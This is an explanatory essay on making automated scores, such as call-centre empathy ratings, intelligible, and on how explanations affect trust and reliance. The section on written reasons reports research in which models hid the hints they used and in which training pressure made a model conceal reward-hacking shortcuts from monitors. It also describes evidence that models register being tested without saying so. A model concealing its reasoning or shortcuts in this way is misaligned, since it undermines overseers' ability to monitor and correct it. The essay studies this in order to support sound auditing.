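Bias against particular groups matters most to the people being scored. The same review cites evidence that language models made different psychiatric recommendations for patients of different races in otherwise comparable cases. A developer can look for a similar bias in call scores by changing only the agent's name in a transcript and scoring each version many times. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single pair of runs will typically differ by about 0.7 through chance alone, which would hide a bias of 0.2. With 100 runs for each name,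 the typical chance difference between the averages falls to 0.07, which is small enough for the bias to be detected. Ways of speaking that mark someone's background are harder to test than names, because they run through the whole transcript and are hard to change without changing what the person said.

### Why written reasons are not a record of the computation

If a language model writes its rating before its reasons, the reasons can't be an account of how it reached the rating, because the model produces text in order and had already written the number. Most users will still read them as an explanation of the number when an interface prints them next to it.

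Reasons that a model writes before the rating can affect it, because they become part of the text from which the model computes the rating. That text also includes the transcript, so an agent's name, or an accent that the transcriber has spelled out, may shift the probabilities of different ratings without appearing in the reasons.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match. *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), from the Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long when it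 left the hint out, and often worked through the options one by one as if that had produced the answer, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13 per cent for one production model. It was only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first, but the test catches only flat contradictions, and the same model left out three quarters of the hints.

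Training can make a model's written reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a good grade in training without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. If those signs are a fair guide to how often the model took shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept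 mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run was small and did not feed into any released model, but the comparison is convincing evidence that the penalty caused the change.

A supplier of analytics would be embarrassed if a language model's explanations for its ratings mentioned an agent's accent, so the supplier has a reason to train the model not to mention accents. The explanations would then look acceptable in an audit, even though the accent might affect the ratings as much as before.

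Written reasons are still useful. In a 2025 OpenAI study that 科学なるほど新聞 also covers, a monitor with access only to a model's actions detected about 60 per cent of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also had access to the reasoning detected 95 per cent. If the reasons for a low empathy score mention the agent's accent, the firm has almost certainly found a fault, but it learns very little if they don't mention it.

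### Looking inside the model

Because the text a model writes can leave things out, researchers have tried reading its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. The need to do this grows as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

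*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a language model's activations into English. The method trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention it. They also revealed traits of users, such as gender or occupation, that the model had picked up from context.

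Such a tool might show that a call-rating model had represented an agent's gender while processing the transcript. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show that gender changed the rating, since a model can represent a fact without using it. To find out, the developer would still have to change the transcript and compare the scores. The tool's descriptions also need checking, because it is trained to produce descriptions that help rebuild the activations and is not directly trained to produce true ones. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by other methods.

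Researchers are not close to a full account of how a model arrives at a rating. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team found that goal difficult and has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had announced a year earlier. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but its researchers don't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

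These teams are looking for misbehaviour in AI systems, and they have access to the activations. A firm that rents a closed model through the internet sees only the text it returns. The firm could use an open model instead, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several popular ones. Most call centres, though, would learn more about the scores from repeated runs and a few hundred calls marked by trained listeners, at a cost they could afford.

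## Letting users question the system

An interface that displays every contribution, error margin, rubric and quotation at once will show more than most people want to read. A designer can instead let users ask for the part they need. Bellotti and Edwards's definition of intelligibility implies a few questions users could ask. Anind Dey, whose toolkit Bellotti and Edwards had criticised, later worked with Brian Lim at Carnegie Mellon University on software that could answer more questions.

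### Eight questions about one score

In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, Lim and Dey (2011) describe eight types of question that their Intelligibility Toolkit can answer. The table applies them to the call that scored 33 on the invented empathy score, 50 + 4*a* − 3*i* − 0.5*s*. The call centre is assumed to pass any call that scores 45 or more.

| Question | Answer for this call |
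|---|---|
| What is the result? | 33, a fail |
| Why? | Compared with the average call, interruptions took off 9 points, silence 5 and a shortage of acknowledging phrases 4 |
| Why not a pass? | The call was 12 points short. With one interruption instead of five, it would have passed |
| How does a call pass? | 4*a* − 3*i* − 0.5*s* must be at least −5 |
| What if two of the interruptions were only "mm-hm"? | Without them the score would be 39, still a fail |
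| What are the inputs? | Two acknowledging phrases, five interruptions, 20 seconds of silence beyond the first ten |
| What other outputs are possible? | A pass |
| How certain is it? | Counting errors typically shift a score by 7.5 points, and this one is 12 below the pass mark |

"Why" and "why not" questions overlap here because a call can only pass or fail. When there are more possible results, "why not" is more useful because it specifies which result the user expected, and so which comparison the software should make.

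A true answer can still mislead. An agent who reads the "why not" answer may conclude that interruptions were the whole problem, but three more acknowledging phrases would also have produced a pass. Removing all the extra silence would have raised the score only to 43. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) address this kind of mistake, in which users infer something false that the explanation never stated. They propose pairing explanations so that one compensates for the other. Here, the interface could show both routes to a pass.

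The eight questions don't cover whether interruptions and silence measure empathy well, or what the firm will do with the score. Lim and Dey's test application had a ninth type of answer, a description of each term, from which the agent could at least learn what the software counts as empathy. To find out whether that measure is valid, the agent would need other evidence, such as a comparison with trained listeners.

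### How the software finds an answer

The test application, Laksa, ran on a phone and told a person's contacts whether that person was available. It inferred this from the person's location, movement and calendar, the phone's ringer setting, the sounds nearby and who was asking. Laksa used three kinds of model, and answering "why" questions required a different method for each.

The software determines availability from rules, such as "if the user is in the office and someone is talking, show Unavailable". For "why", it lists the conditions of the rule that applied. For "why not", it takes a rule that would have given the expected status and lists the unmet conditions. For "how to", it lists the conditions of every rule that leads to that status, and for "what if", it runs the rules again with values the user chooses.

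The software inferred movement using a decision tree, which applies one test after another until it reaches a label such as "walking". To explain why it chose that label, the software reports the tests along the path. To explain why the label was not "cycling", it finds a path that ends in cycling and reports the tests that came out differently. In one of Lim and Dey's examples, the phone was tilted too far and the movement was not vigorous enough. A tree may have many paths to the same label, so the designer has to decide which one to report. The path with the fewest failed tests is an obvious choice.

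For sound, Laksa used a *naive Bayes classifier*, which treats each feature of a recording as a separate piece of evidence. To compare talking with music, it calculates

log [P(talking | sound) / P(music | sound)] = log [P(talking) / P(music)] + Σ log [P(*xᵢ* | talking) / P(*xᵢ* | music)]

where each *xᵢ* is a feature, such as the amount of silence. A positive term is evidence for talking and a negative one is evidence for music, so the software can draw each term as a bar. Suppose talking and music are equally common, the amount of silence is four times as likely in music, and the changes in pitch are twice as likely in talking. The odds are then two to one for music, which gives a certainty of 67 per cent. The explanation would show a long bar for silence pointing towards music and a bar half as long for pitch pointing the other way.

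A language model that rates calls has no rules, decision path or list of terms that the software can display. The interface can still handle "what if" questions by changing the transcript and comparing average ratings over many runs.

### Which answers people use

Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested several of these questions in a 2009 experiment with more than 200 people. They showed participants examples of a system's behaviour, some with explanations and some without, then tested how well they understood the system. The explanations answered "why", "why not", "how to" or "what if". People who read "why" answers understood the system better and trusted it more. "Why not" answers led to a poorer understanding than "why" answers, though people still performed adequately.

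In Lim and Dey's study of Laksa, people could choose their own questions. Twelve people walked around a university campus, where they each acted out three to six scenarios and thought aloud as they used the application. In one scenario, the phone rang loudly while the participant was looking for a book in the library. The caller had seen the participant listed as available because Laksa had placed them in a nearby office.

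One participant used "what if" to investigate this. She set the location to the library and the ringer to silent, and Laksa correctly showed "Semi-Available". The rule worked, so the error was probably in what the phone had sensed. A call-centre agent could use the same method to tell a miscounted interruption from an unreasonable pass mark.

Other people chose less suitable questions or misread the answers. Several asked "how to" and compared the conditions with the current inputs by hand, when "why not" would have picked out the relevant condition. One complained about the "excessive use of negatives" in the "why not" answers, which may also help to explain the weaker results in 2009. Another read that she would be semi-available if she were in the library, and thought this meant Laksa knew she was there. People also made mistakes with "what if". One forgot to change the location from the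 office to the library, so the test could not answer her question.

People can also overlook the effect of something that is missing. Stumpf's *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible* presents AutoCoder, a program that labels segments of transcripts. An earlier study had shown that users did not realise a missing word or punctuation mark could affect a label, so AutoCoder's explanations include statements such as "The absence of '?' often means that a segment is 'Info Gained'". Call-scoring tools have the same problem. If an agent gets a low mark for never acknowledging the customer's feelings, the interface has no phrase in the recording to highlight.

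### Showing certainty

Laksa's users liked the certainty figure because it was a single number, but they judged for themselves how high it needed to be. One regarded anything above 50 per cent as "good enough". Another accepted that a friend was listening to music because Laksa showed 93 per cent certainty, and was confused to learn that the friend was in a meeting.

The same two researchers examined certainty in a large controlled experiment with one application that tracked location and another that recognised sounds. Explanations improved people's impressions of applications that were highly certain, but harmed their impressions of applications that behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty.

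Users may be justified in thinking less of an application when it shows a low certainty figure, so their reaction may not be a good reason to leave the figure off the screen. If the figures are accurate, an application that is right today with 55 per cent certainty will be wrong on nearly half of similar occasions. But the experiment shows that a supplier who judges explanations by how much customers like the product has a reason to hide low certainty.

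Explanations can also change whom people blame. After the library incident, some participants were annoyed with Laksa, some with themselves and some with the colleague who had called. When they learned that imprecise location sensing was the cause, three forgave Laksa because they saw that the task was hard. Two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected it to be as precise indoors as satellite navigation is outdoors. An explanation of what went wrong may therefore need to include what the technology can reasonably do.

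### What-if controls and visible weights

A what-if control lets users ask, as often as they like, how the output would change if the inputs were different. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested such controls on 199 online workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. They built a model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept, by adding up 15 weighted attributes such as test scores. The applicants were invented, but their profiles matched a real university's statistics.

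Participants used one of four interfaces or, in the control group, saw only a list of the attributes. The "white-box" interfaces had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while the "black-box" ones showed just an applicant's attributes and the result. Each type came in an interactive version, in which users could change an applicant's attributes, and a static version, in which they could only browse existing profiles. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz on how the algorithm worked. These are the averages implied by the paper's regression results:

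| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces significantly improved understanding, but their figures do not support this for the static black-box version. Its advantage over the list was 0.55 of a correct answer, with a standard error of 0.45. They also report that interactivity added about two correct answers and the white-box design about one, but those numbers appear to come from a comparison that merged the control group with the static black-box group. In direct comparisons between the interfaces, interactivity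 added 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and the bar chart added 0.6 to 0.8. Both seem to help, but the evidence for interactivity is stronger.

It is less clear why interactivity helped. People with the controls spent longer on the task and could see the result for any applicant they made up. The paper describes the recorded time as time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests that participants could still use the tool during the quiz. If so, some may have looked up answers by entering the values in the question. That would show that the tool was useful, but not that they had learned how the algorithm worked. A later experiment, on explanations of what would have to change to get a different result, kept the available information equal and varied who controlled the settings. User control changed how people explored but did not improve their understanding,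 and it made the task more demanding and frustrating.

The white-box groups did better on the quiz but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. A firm evaluating an interface therefore has reason to test what agents can work out from it, as well as ask them whether they find it clear.

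Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but the margin of error was about half a point either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also hidden the names of three attributes to keep people from relying on what they already believed about admissions, and some participants said this made them distrust the algorithm. The same names were hidden from everyone, so this can't have favoured one interface, but it may have limited how much people trusted any of them. Other participants objected to an algorithm deciding admissions at all, or wanted to put their case to a person, and a clearer explanation would not address either objection.

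Spending five to seven extra minutes is reasonable for an agent who wants to understand a disputed score, but not for one who receives dozens of scores a day. What-if controls also suit some inputs better than others. Lim and Dey offered them for Laksa's overall availability but not for sound recognition, because it doesn't help users much to know that a different spectral entropy would have changed the result.

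### Complete and accurate explanations

A designer can keep an answer short by leaving parts out or by describing a simpler process than the real one. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separate these choices in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. *Completeness* is how much of the underlying system an explanation describes, and *soundness* is how truthful each part of the explanation is. In the empathy example, "interruptions lowered your score" is sound but incomplete. "Your score depends on how often you interrupt" is unsound if it implies that nothing else counts. Listing only the three largest contributions reduces completeness, whereas LIME loses some soundness by using a simpler model.

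Kulesza and colleagues tested the effect on 17 people with no background in computer science. A program recommended up to eight songs to each participant. It found Last.fm listeners with similar tastes, collected songs by artists those listeners played, and used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. Participants received explanations on paper and had to say why they thought the program had chosen each song.

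| Group | How the explanation described the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty shown? | Overview of the whole process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
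| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature of the song | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers scored each participant's mental model, meaning their working idea of how the program made its choices, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. People with the fullest and most accurate explanations had three of the top four scores and were the only ones to describe the song selection correctly. Most of the medium group scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. People also found explanations with very low soundness more mentally demanding and stopped trusting them.

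Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but that ranking is tentative because each group had only about four people. The scoring may also favour completeness, since people who have read about more of a system can make more correct statements about it. The group with both qualities did better than the groups with only one, which suggests that neither quality can make up for a lack of the other.

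These people had agreed to sit and discuss a playlist with a researcher, so they had time for detail. Laksa's users, who were walking about with a phone-based service in mind, complained when it listed as many as nine reasons for one result. Most paid attention to only one to three features of a movement or sound. An agent between calls is probably more like Laksa's users, but may want all the detail when preparing for a pay review.

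### A short answer first

*Progressive disclosure* is a design rule meant to serve both situations. The interface starts with a short explanation and gives more detail when the user asks. Springer and Whittaker came to favour this approach after finding that explanations of their mood meter could undermine users' confidence.

Lim and Dey recommend offering users one to three types of question at a time, in a particular order. Users first see the system's result and how certain it is. They can then ask "why", look at the inputs, or see how likely the alternatives were. Someone who expected a different result can next ask "why not" or compare the inputs with what the expected result normally requires. After looking at the inputs, users can also ask "what if", because they now know which values they can change. The order came from a participant's suggestion of a flow chart, and Lim and Dey had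 not yet tested it when they published it.

A small experiment supports the general idea. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), 32 people read either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind a property recommendation tool, all at once or in stages, and then critiqued the tool in writing. Those who read the detailed account in stages wrote the best critiques and reported a mental workload similar to that of people who read summaries. Those who read the detailed account all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who read summaries. Participants nevertheless preferred the summaries. With only about eight people per condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in workload.

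Language models offer another way to avoid a crowded menu, because an agent can type "why did I fail?" without choosing among eight question types. The reasons a model gives may not be the real ones, so the safest design would use it only to interpret the question and have the scoring software calculate the answer. The agent still has to think of the question, though, and someone who doesn't know that silence affects the score is unlikely to ask about it. A chat box should therefore come with the list of inputs.

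Progressive disclosure has the same weakness, since users see the detail only if something makes them look for it. People checking on a friend through Laksa mostly looked only at the current readings, and asked further questions once they thought a result was wrong. The participant who trusted the 93 per cent figure did not suspect the result, although it was false. Agents whose calls get undeservedly high scores will probably not open the details. A manager who reads hundreds of scores will rarely go past the first screen.

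Users may also see no point in looking. Kulesza and colleagues cite research by Bunt and others in which people with no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in explanations of it. A firm could therefore put the proxy, the error margin and the missing data three clicks down, find that hardly anyone opened them, and conclude that agents did not care.

The first screen should therefore show whatever would most change how a reader uses the score, even if it makes the product look worse. For the invented call, that might be "33, below the pass mark of 45; counts phrases, interruptions and silence; typically out by 7 or 8 points". Individual contributions and the formula can appear after a click. The hospital's care algorithm would have needed only the words "predicts next year's medical costs" next to each patient's score. If those words had been behind a click,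 doctors would have had little reason to look for them, because the scores looked plausible.

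## What showing the measurement does to trust

A supplier may object that listing a score's weaknesses on the first screen will make people trust the product less. Experiments suggest that this depends largely on whether people received the score they expected. A loss of trust also may not always be bad.

### Peer grades with three levels of explanation

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) opens with a dispute over homework grades in a large class. Students noticed that some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair, but were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades.

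Kizilcec tested whether the same thing would happen to 103 people on an online course. Each of them had written an essay and graded it themselves. Several other learners graded it too, and an algorithm combined these peer grades, correcting for graders who seemed harsh, lenient or unreliable. Learners then saw their final grade with one of three explanations, which Kizilcec assigned at random:

- *Low*: one sentence, which presented the number as the grade their peers had given and didn't mention the adjustment.
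- *Medium*: a short paragraph explaining that an algorithm had adjusted the grades for the graders' bias and accuracy, and naming the statistical procedure.
- *High*: the same paragraph, plus each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

On the same page, learners answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A learner's expectations counted as violated if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

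| Explanation | Learners | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Medium | 34 | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| High | 30 | 3.89 | 2.77 |

With the low explanation, disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than the others did. The gap disappeared with the medium explanation and came back with the high one. Overall trust did not differ significantly among the three explanations, so an experiment that ignored learners' expectations would have missed this pattern.

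On average, disappointed learners who saw Kizilcec's medium explanation trusted the system 0.70 points more than those who saw the low one, while learners who got the grade they expected trusted it 0.48 points less. About two fifths of the narrowing in the trust gap between the two groups therefore came from lower trust among satisfied learners. Kizilcec concludes that the medium explanation restored the trust of disappointed learners and made no difference to the rest, but each of these groups probably had only 15 to 20 people, too few to distinguish either change from chance. The evidence is stronger for the gap as a whole, which varied significantly with the explanation.

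Kizilcec suggests two reasons why the medium explanation worked best for disappointed learners. The extra figures may have confused people, since those who saw them reported understanding the system less well than the medium group did. Or the figures may have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. According to procedural justice theory, people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure was fair, and the medium explanation described the algorithm as a correction for unfair graders.

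A third possibility is that the figures gave learners a good reason for doubt. Someone whose peers had graded the same essay very differently could reasonably doubt that any adjustment would produce the right grade. Kizilcec cites earlier research in which 66 per cent of median peer grades on an online course fell within 10 per cent of the instructor's grade, so about a third did not. Some disappointed learners may have been graded inaccurately, while others had overrated their essays. No instructor graded the essays in this experiment, so nobody can tell which learners were right to lose trust.

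The medium explanation also gave learners nothing to check. It reassured them about the measurement without showing whether their own grades had been treated sensibly, and few would have known what "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades" does. Only the high explanation let a learner say, for example, that the algorithm had put too much weight on one harsh grader, and that explanation left disappointed learners with the least trust.

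A newer experiment had partly different results. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026) describes how 227 people used a dating site that, according to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the researchers had made up. They designed it to fall short of people's expectations, meet them or exceed them. Detailed explanations increased trust when the site did better or worse than expected, while concise ones worked better when it did about as well as expected. Both experiments suggest that surprised people pay more attention to an explanation, but in the newer one more detail did not reduce their trust. One reason may be that the detail concerned the matching algorithm, whereas Kizilcec's learners also saw the marks that other people had given them.

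### A mood meter that worked

Springer and Whittaker studied the same problem with a working version of the E-meter, the gauge that had moved at random in their earlier pilot. They trained it on 6,249 short entries by 164 users of EmotiCal, an app in which people wrote about their day and rated their mood. Their model was a linear regression on the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. Each word has a fixed positive or negative weight, and the meter adds up the weights of the words someone types.

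The E-meter was a weak measure of mood. On entries held back for testing, its predictions accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's mood ratings (R² = 0.25). On average it was wrong by 0.95 points on a scale from −3 to 3, or about 16 points on the gauge's 0–100 scale. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was only about 13 per cent smaller than if it had predicted the average mood for every entry, because √(1 − 0.25) is about 0.87.

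Springer and Whittaker built two versions with the same model. One showed only the gauge, which filled and turned green for positive writing and emptied and turned red for negative writing. The other also coloured each word by its weight, from green through yellow and orange to red. Because the model is a sum of word weights, the colours show nearly everything it does.

In an online experiment, 41 people wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience using one of the versions. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how positive their writing was, how positive the meter's assessment of it was, and how accurate the meter was. The difference between the first two ratings measures the expectation violation. If someone rated their writing as strongly negative (1) and the meter's assessment as slightly negative (3), the violation is 2.

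The researchers fitted this equation to the accuracy ratings:

perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736*v* − 1.406*w* + 1.057*vw*

where *v* is the expectation violation, and *w* is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for those who saw only the gauge. Putting in values for *v* and *w* gives the following predictions.

| Expectation violation | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
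| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The two lines cross where 1.406 = 1.057*v*, at a violation of about 1.3 points. Coloured words therefore lowered the rating when the meter and people differed by no more than a point, and raised it when they differed by two points or more. The straight lines can't hold for very large violations, because at four points the predicted rating for the gauge alone is 0.05, below the bottom of the scale.

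The published table contains an error that affects how far the result can be trusted. It gives a standard error of 0.198 for the effect of coloured words at zero violation. That effect is the difference between the two groups' starting values, and the starting value for the gauge-only group has a standard error of 0.377. In an ordinary regression, the difference can't have a smaller standard error than either starting value. The standard error of 0.601 for the effect of violation is too large for a similar reason, so the two figures were almost certainly swapped. The same numbers appear in Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, a short paper on the experiment, and in Springer's thesis.

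If the figures were swapped, coloured words lowered trust in the meter by 1.4 points among people whose expectations it met, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The *p*-value would be about 0.025 instead of the 0.007 in the table. The coefficients and the point where the lines cross would stay the same, but a sample of 41 people gives only a rough estimate of that point.

People's comments help to explain the pattern. Those with only the gauge had little to judge it by except whether it agreed with them, and the further its result was from what they expected, the less accurate they rated it (a correlation of −0.90). When it disagreed, they had no way to find out why, and one decided that it was measuring their typing speed. People with coloured words could see that the meter was at least responding to what they wrote. One thought it had "rated them almost correctly" even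 though the overall result was unexpected.

The colours also exposed mistakes that a satisfied user of the plain gauge would never have noticed. One person wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw "thrilled" count as very positive, because the model scores each word without its context. Another objected that "family" was green although their own family was bad for them. The word's weight reflected what "family" usually meant to the 164 EmotiCal users, and may have been right for most people.

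### Before and after using the meter

People may expect to like a detailed display more than they do in practice. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had 74 people use both versions of the meter, half starting with each. Beforehand, participants watched animations of both versions responding to Latin filler text and predicted how accurate each would be. They gave the coloured words an average of 4.57 and the plain gauge 4.24. The difference is small, and the evidence for it is modest. The paper reports a *t* statistic of 5.452 with a *p*-value of 0.022, but those numbers are consistent only if 5.452 is an *F* statistic, which corresponds to a *t* of about 2.3.

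After using both versions, 37 people said they would choose the coloured words in future and 37 said they would choose the plain gauge. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly either. People who chose the coloured words generally liked seeing how the meter worked. Thirteen people found the colours distracting, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload. Others were put off when the meter made a mistake. One participant, who had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, saw the meter mark it as unimportant and "couldn't get past that".

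Of the people who chose the plain gauge, 24 per cent, or about nine, preferred it because they mistakenly believed it considered the context of their writing rather than individual words. Both versions used the same model, which considered only individual words. These participants had used both versions, but still thought the one that showed them less was more capable. If those nine had known that the model was the same and changed their votes, the result would have been 46 to 28 for the coloured words.

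The two longer papers also report the same set of interviews with 12 students. Six saw coloured words as they typed. The others had only the gauge until they finished, when they could press a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student in the second group had called the gauge inaccurate and impossible to interpret. After pressing the button, the student could explain that the gauge had scored a sentence about a best friend's arrest too positively because it contained the words "best friend". The student still thought the score was wrong, but now had a specific and correct reason.

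Four of the 12 thought the colours contradicted the gauge. One had more green words than red in a passage that the gauge rated slightly negative, and eventually worked out that a strongly negative word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. The meter would have been easier to follow if it had displayed each word's contribution as a number. For example, listing "upset" as −12 and four green words as +2 each would have made it obvious why the result was negative.

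Several students also objected that the meter treated "I" as slightly negative. Springer and Whittaker defend the weight because other research links frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. But a link that holds on average can still be wrong for a particular text, and a person who writes "I got the job" can fairly object to losing points for "I". The colours let people raise that objection, but they don't show why the weight is negative, so people may also dismiss a word that does carry some information.

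### Average effects across many studies

If showing a measurement raises some people's trust and lowers other people's, the average may hardly change. This could be why some experiments, such as Cheng and colleagues' on university admissions, have shown no significant effect on trust.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), though the paper gives 0.194 in places. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in explainability would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

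The confidence interval is narrow because there are so many studies, but it describes only the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, and that the underlying correlations have a variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, most would lie between roughly 0 and 0.37. A firm that added explanations to its product could therefore see a useful increase in trust or none at all.

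The average also combines very different studies. Some of the 90 concern data governance or bias, and the explanations range from readable models to interactive charts. Most of the research predates the use of language models to score people. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet they also count 30 studies that measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation. It isn't clear how those studies yielded a correlation. When the same people rated both a system's explanations and their trust in it, some of the correlation may come from a general liking for the product.

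People can also trust a system for reasons other than its explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its data and calculations, but trusted it mostly because it was made by researchers rather than a company. Similarly, a call-centre agent might trust a score because the union helped choose the measure, without ever looking at the formula.

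### Trust and appropriate reliance

Greater trust is an improvement only if the score is trustworthy. Researchers distinguish *trust*, an attitude, from *reliance*, which is what people do with a system's output. A person may trust a system but ignore its output, or follow output they distrust because their employer requires it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

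Suppose that two supervisors each review the same 100 automatic call scores, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong scores accepted | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |

Both supervisors rely on the system equally often, and both might give it the same rating on a trust questionnaire. But Supervisor A can usually tell a right score from a wrong one, while Supervisor B accepts 80 per cent of each, as someone choosing at random might. Researchers would say that B *over-relies* on the system in 16 cases, by accepting wrong scores, and *under-relies* on it in another 16, by rejecting right ones.

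Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three approaches. Ten experiments checked only whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. This approach can't distinguish someone who used the AI well from someone who already had the right answer and ignored the AI.

Another ten experiments dealt with this by recording what people decided before they saw the advice. They then calculated two fractions:

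relative AI reliance = wrong answers that people changed to the AI's right one / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers that people kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a good result requires high scores on both. The remaining two experiments classified each combination of first decision, advice and final decision as a beneficial or harmful influence by the AI.

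These experiments give little evidence that showing people what went into a result is enough. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on input features, which include contribution charts and coloured words, as having no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only two studies for this. They report better results for designs that make people stop and think, and for second opinions. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work, so experienced supervisors might do better. However, the SHAP experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included professional fraud analysts, and the charts did not make users of any version reliably more accurate.

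The most worrying result comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, including Vaughan and Wallach. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see how the model calculated its predictions were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The extra numbers probably distracted them from the apartment itself.

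People may have missed these mistakes, when users of the mood meter found so many, because the two displays gave them different things to check. A coloured word appears in a sentence the reader has just written, and the reader knows what it means. A list of weights for bedrooms and bathrooms looks reasonable in general, and people have to notice for themselves that this apartment is unusual. This is another reason to link each count in call scoring to the recording.

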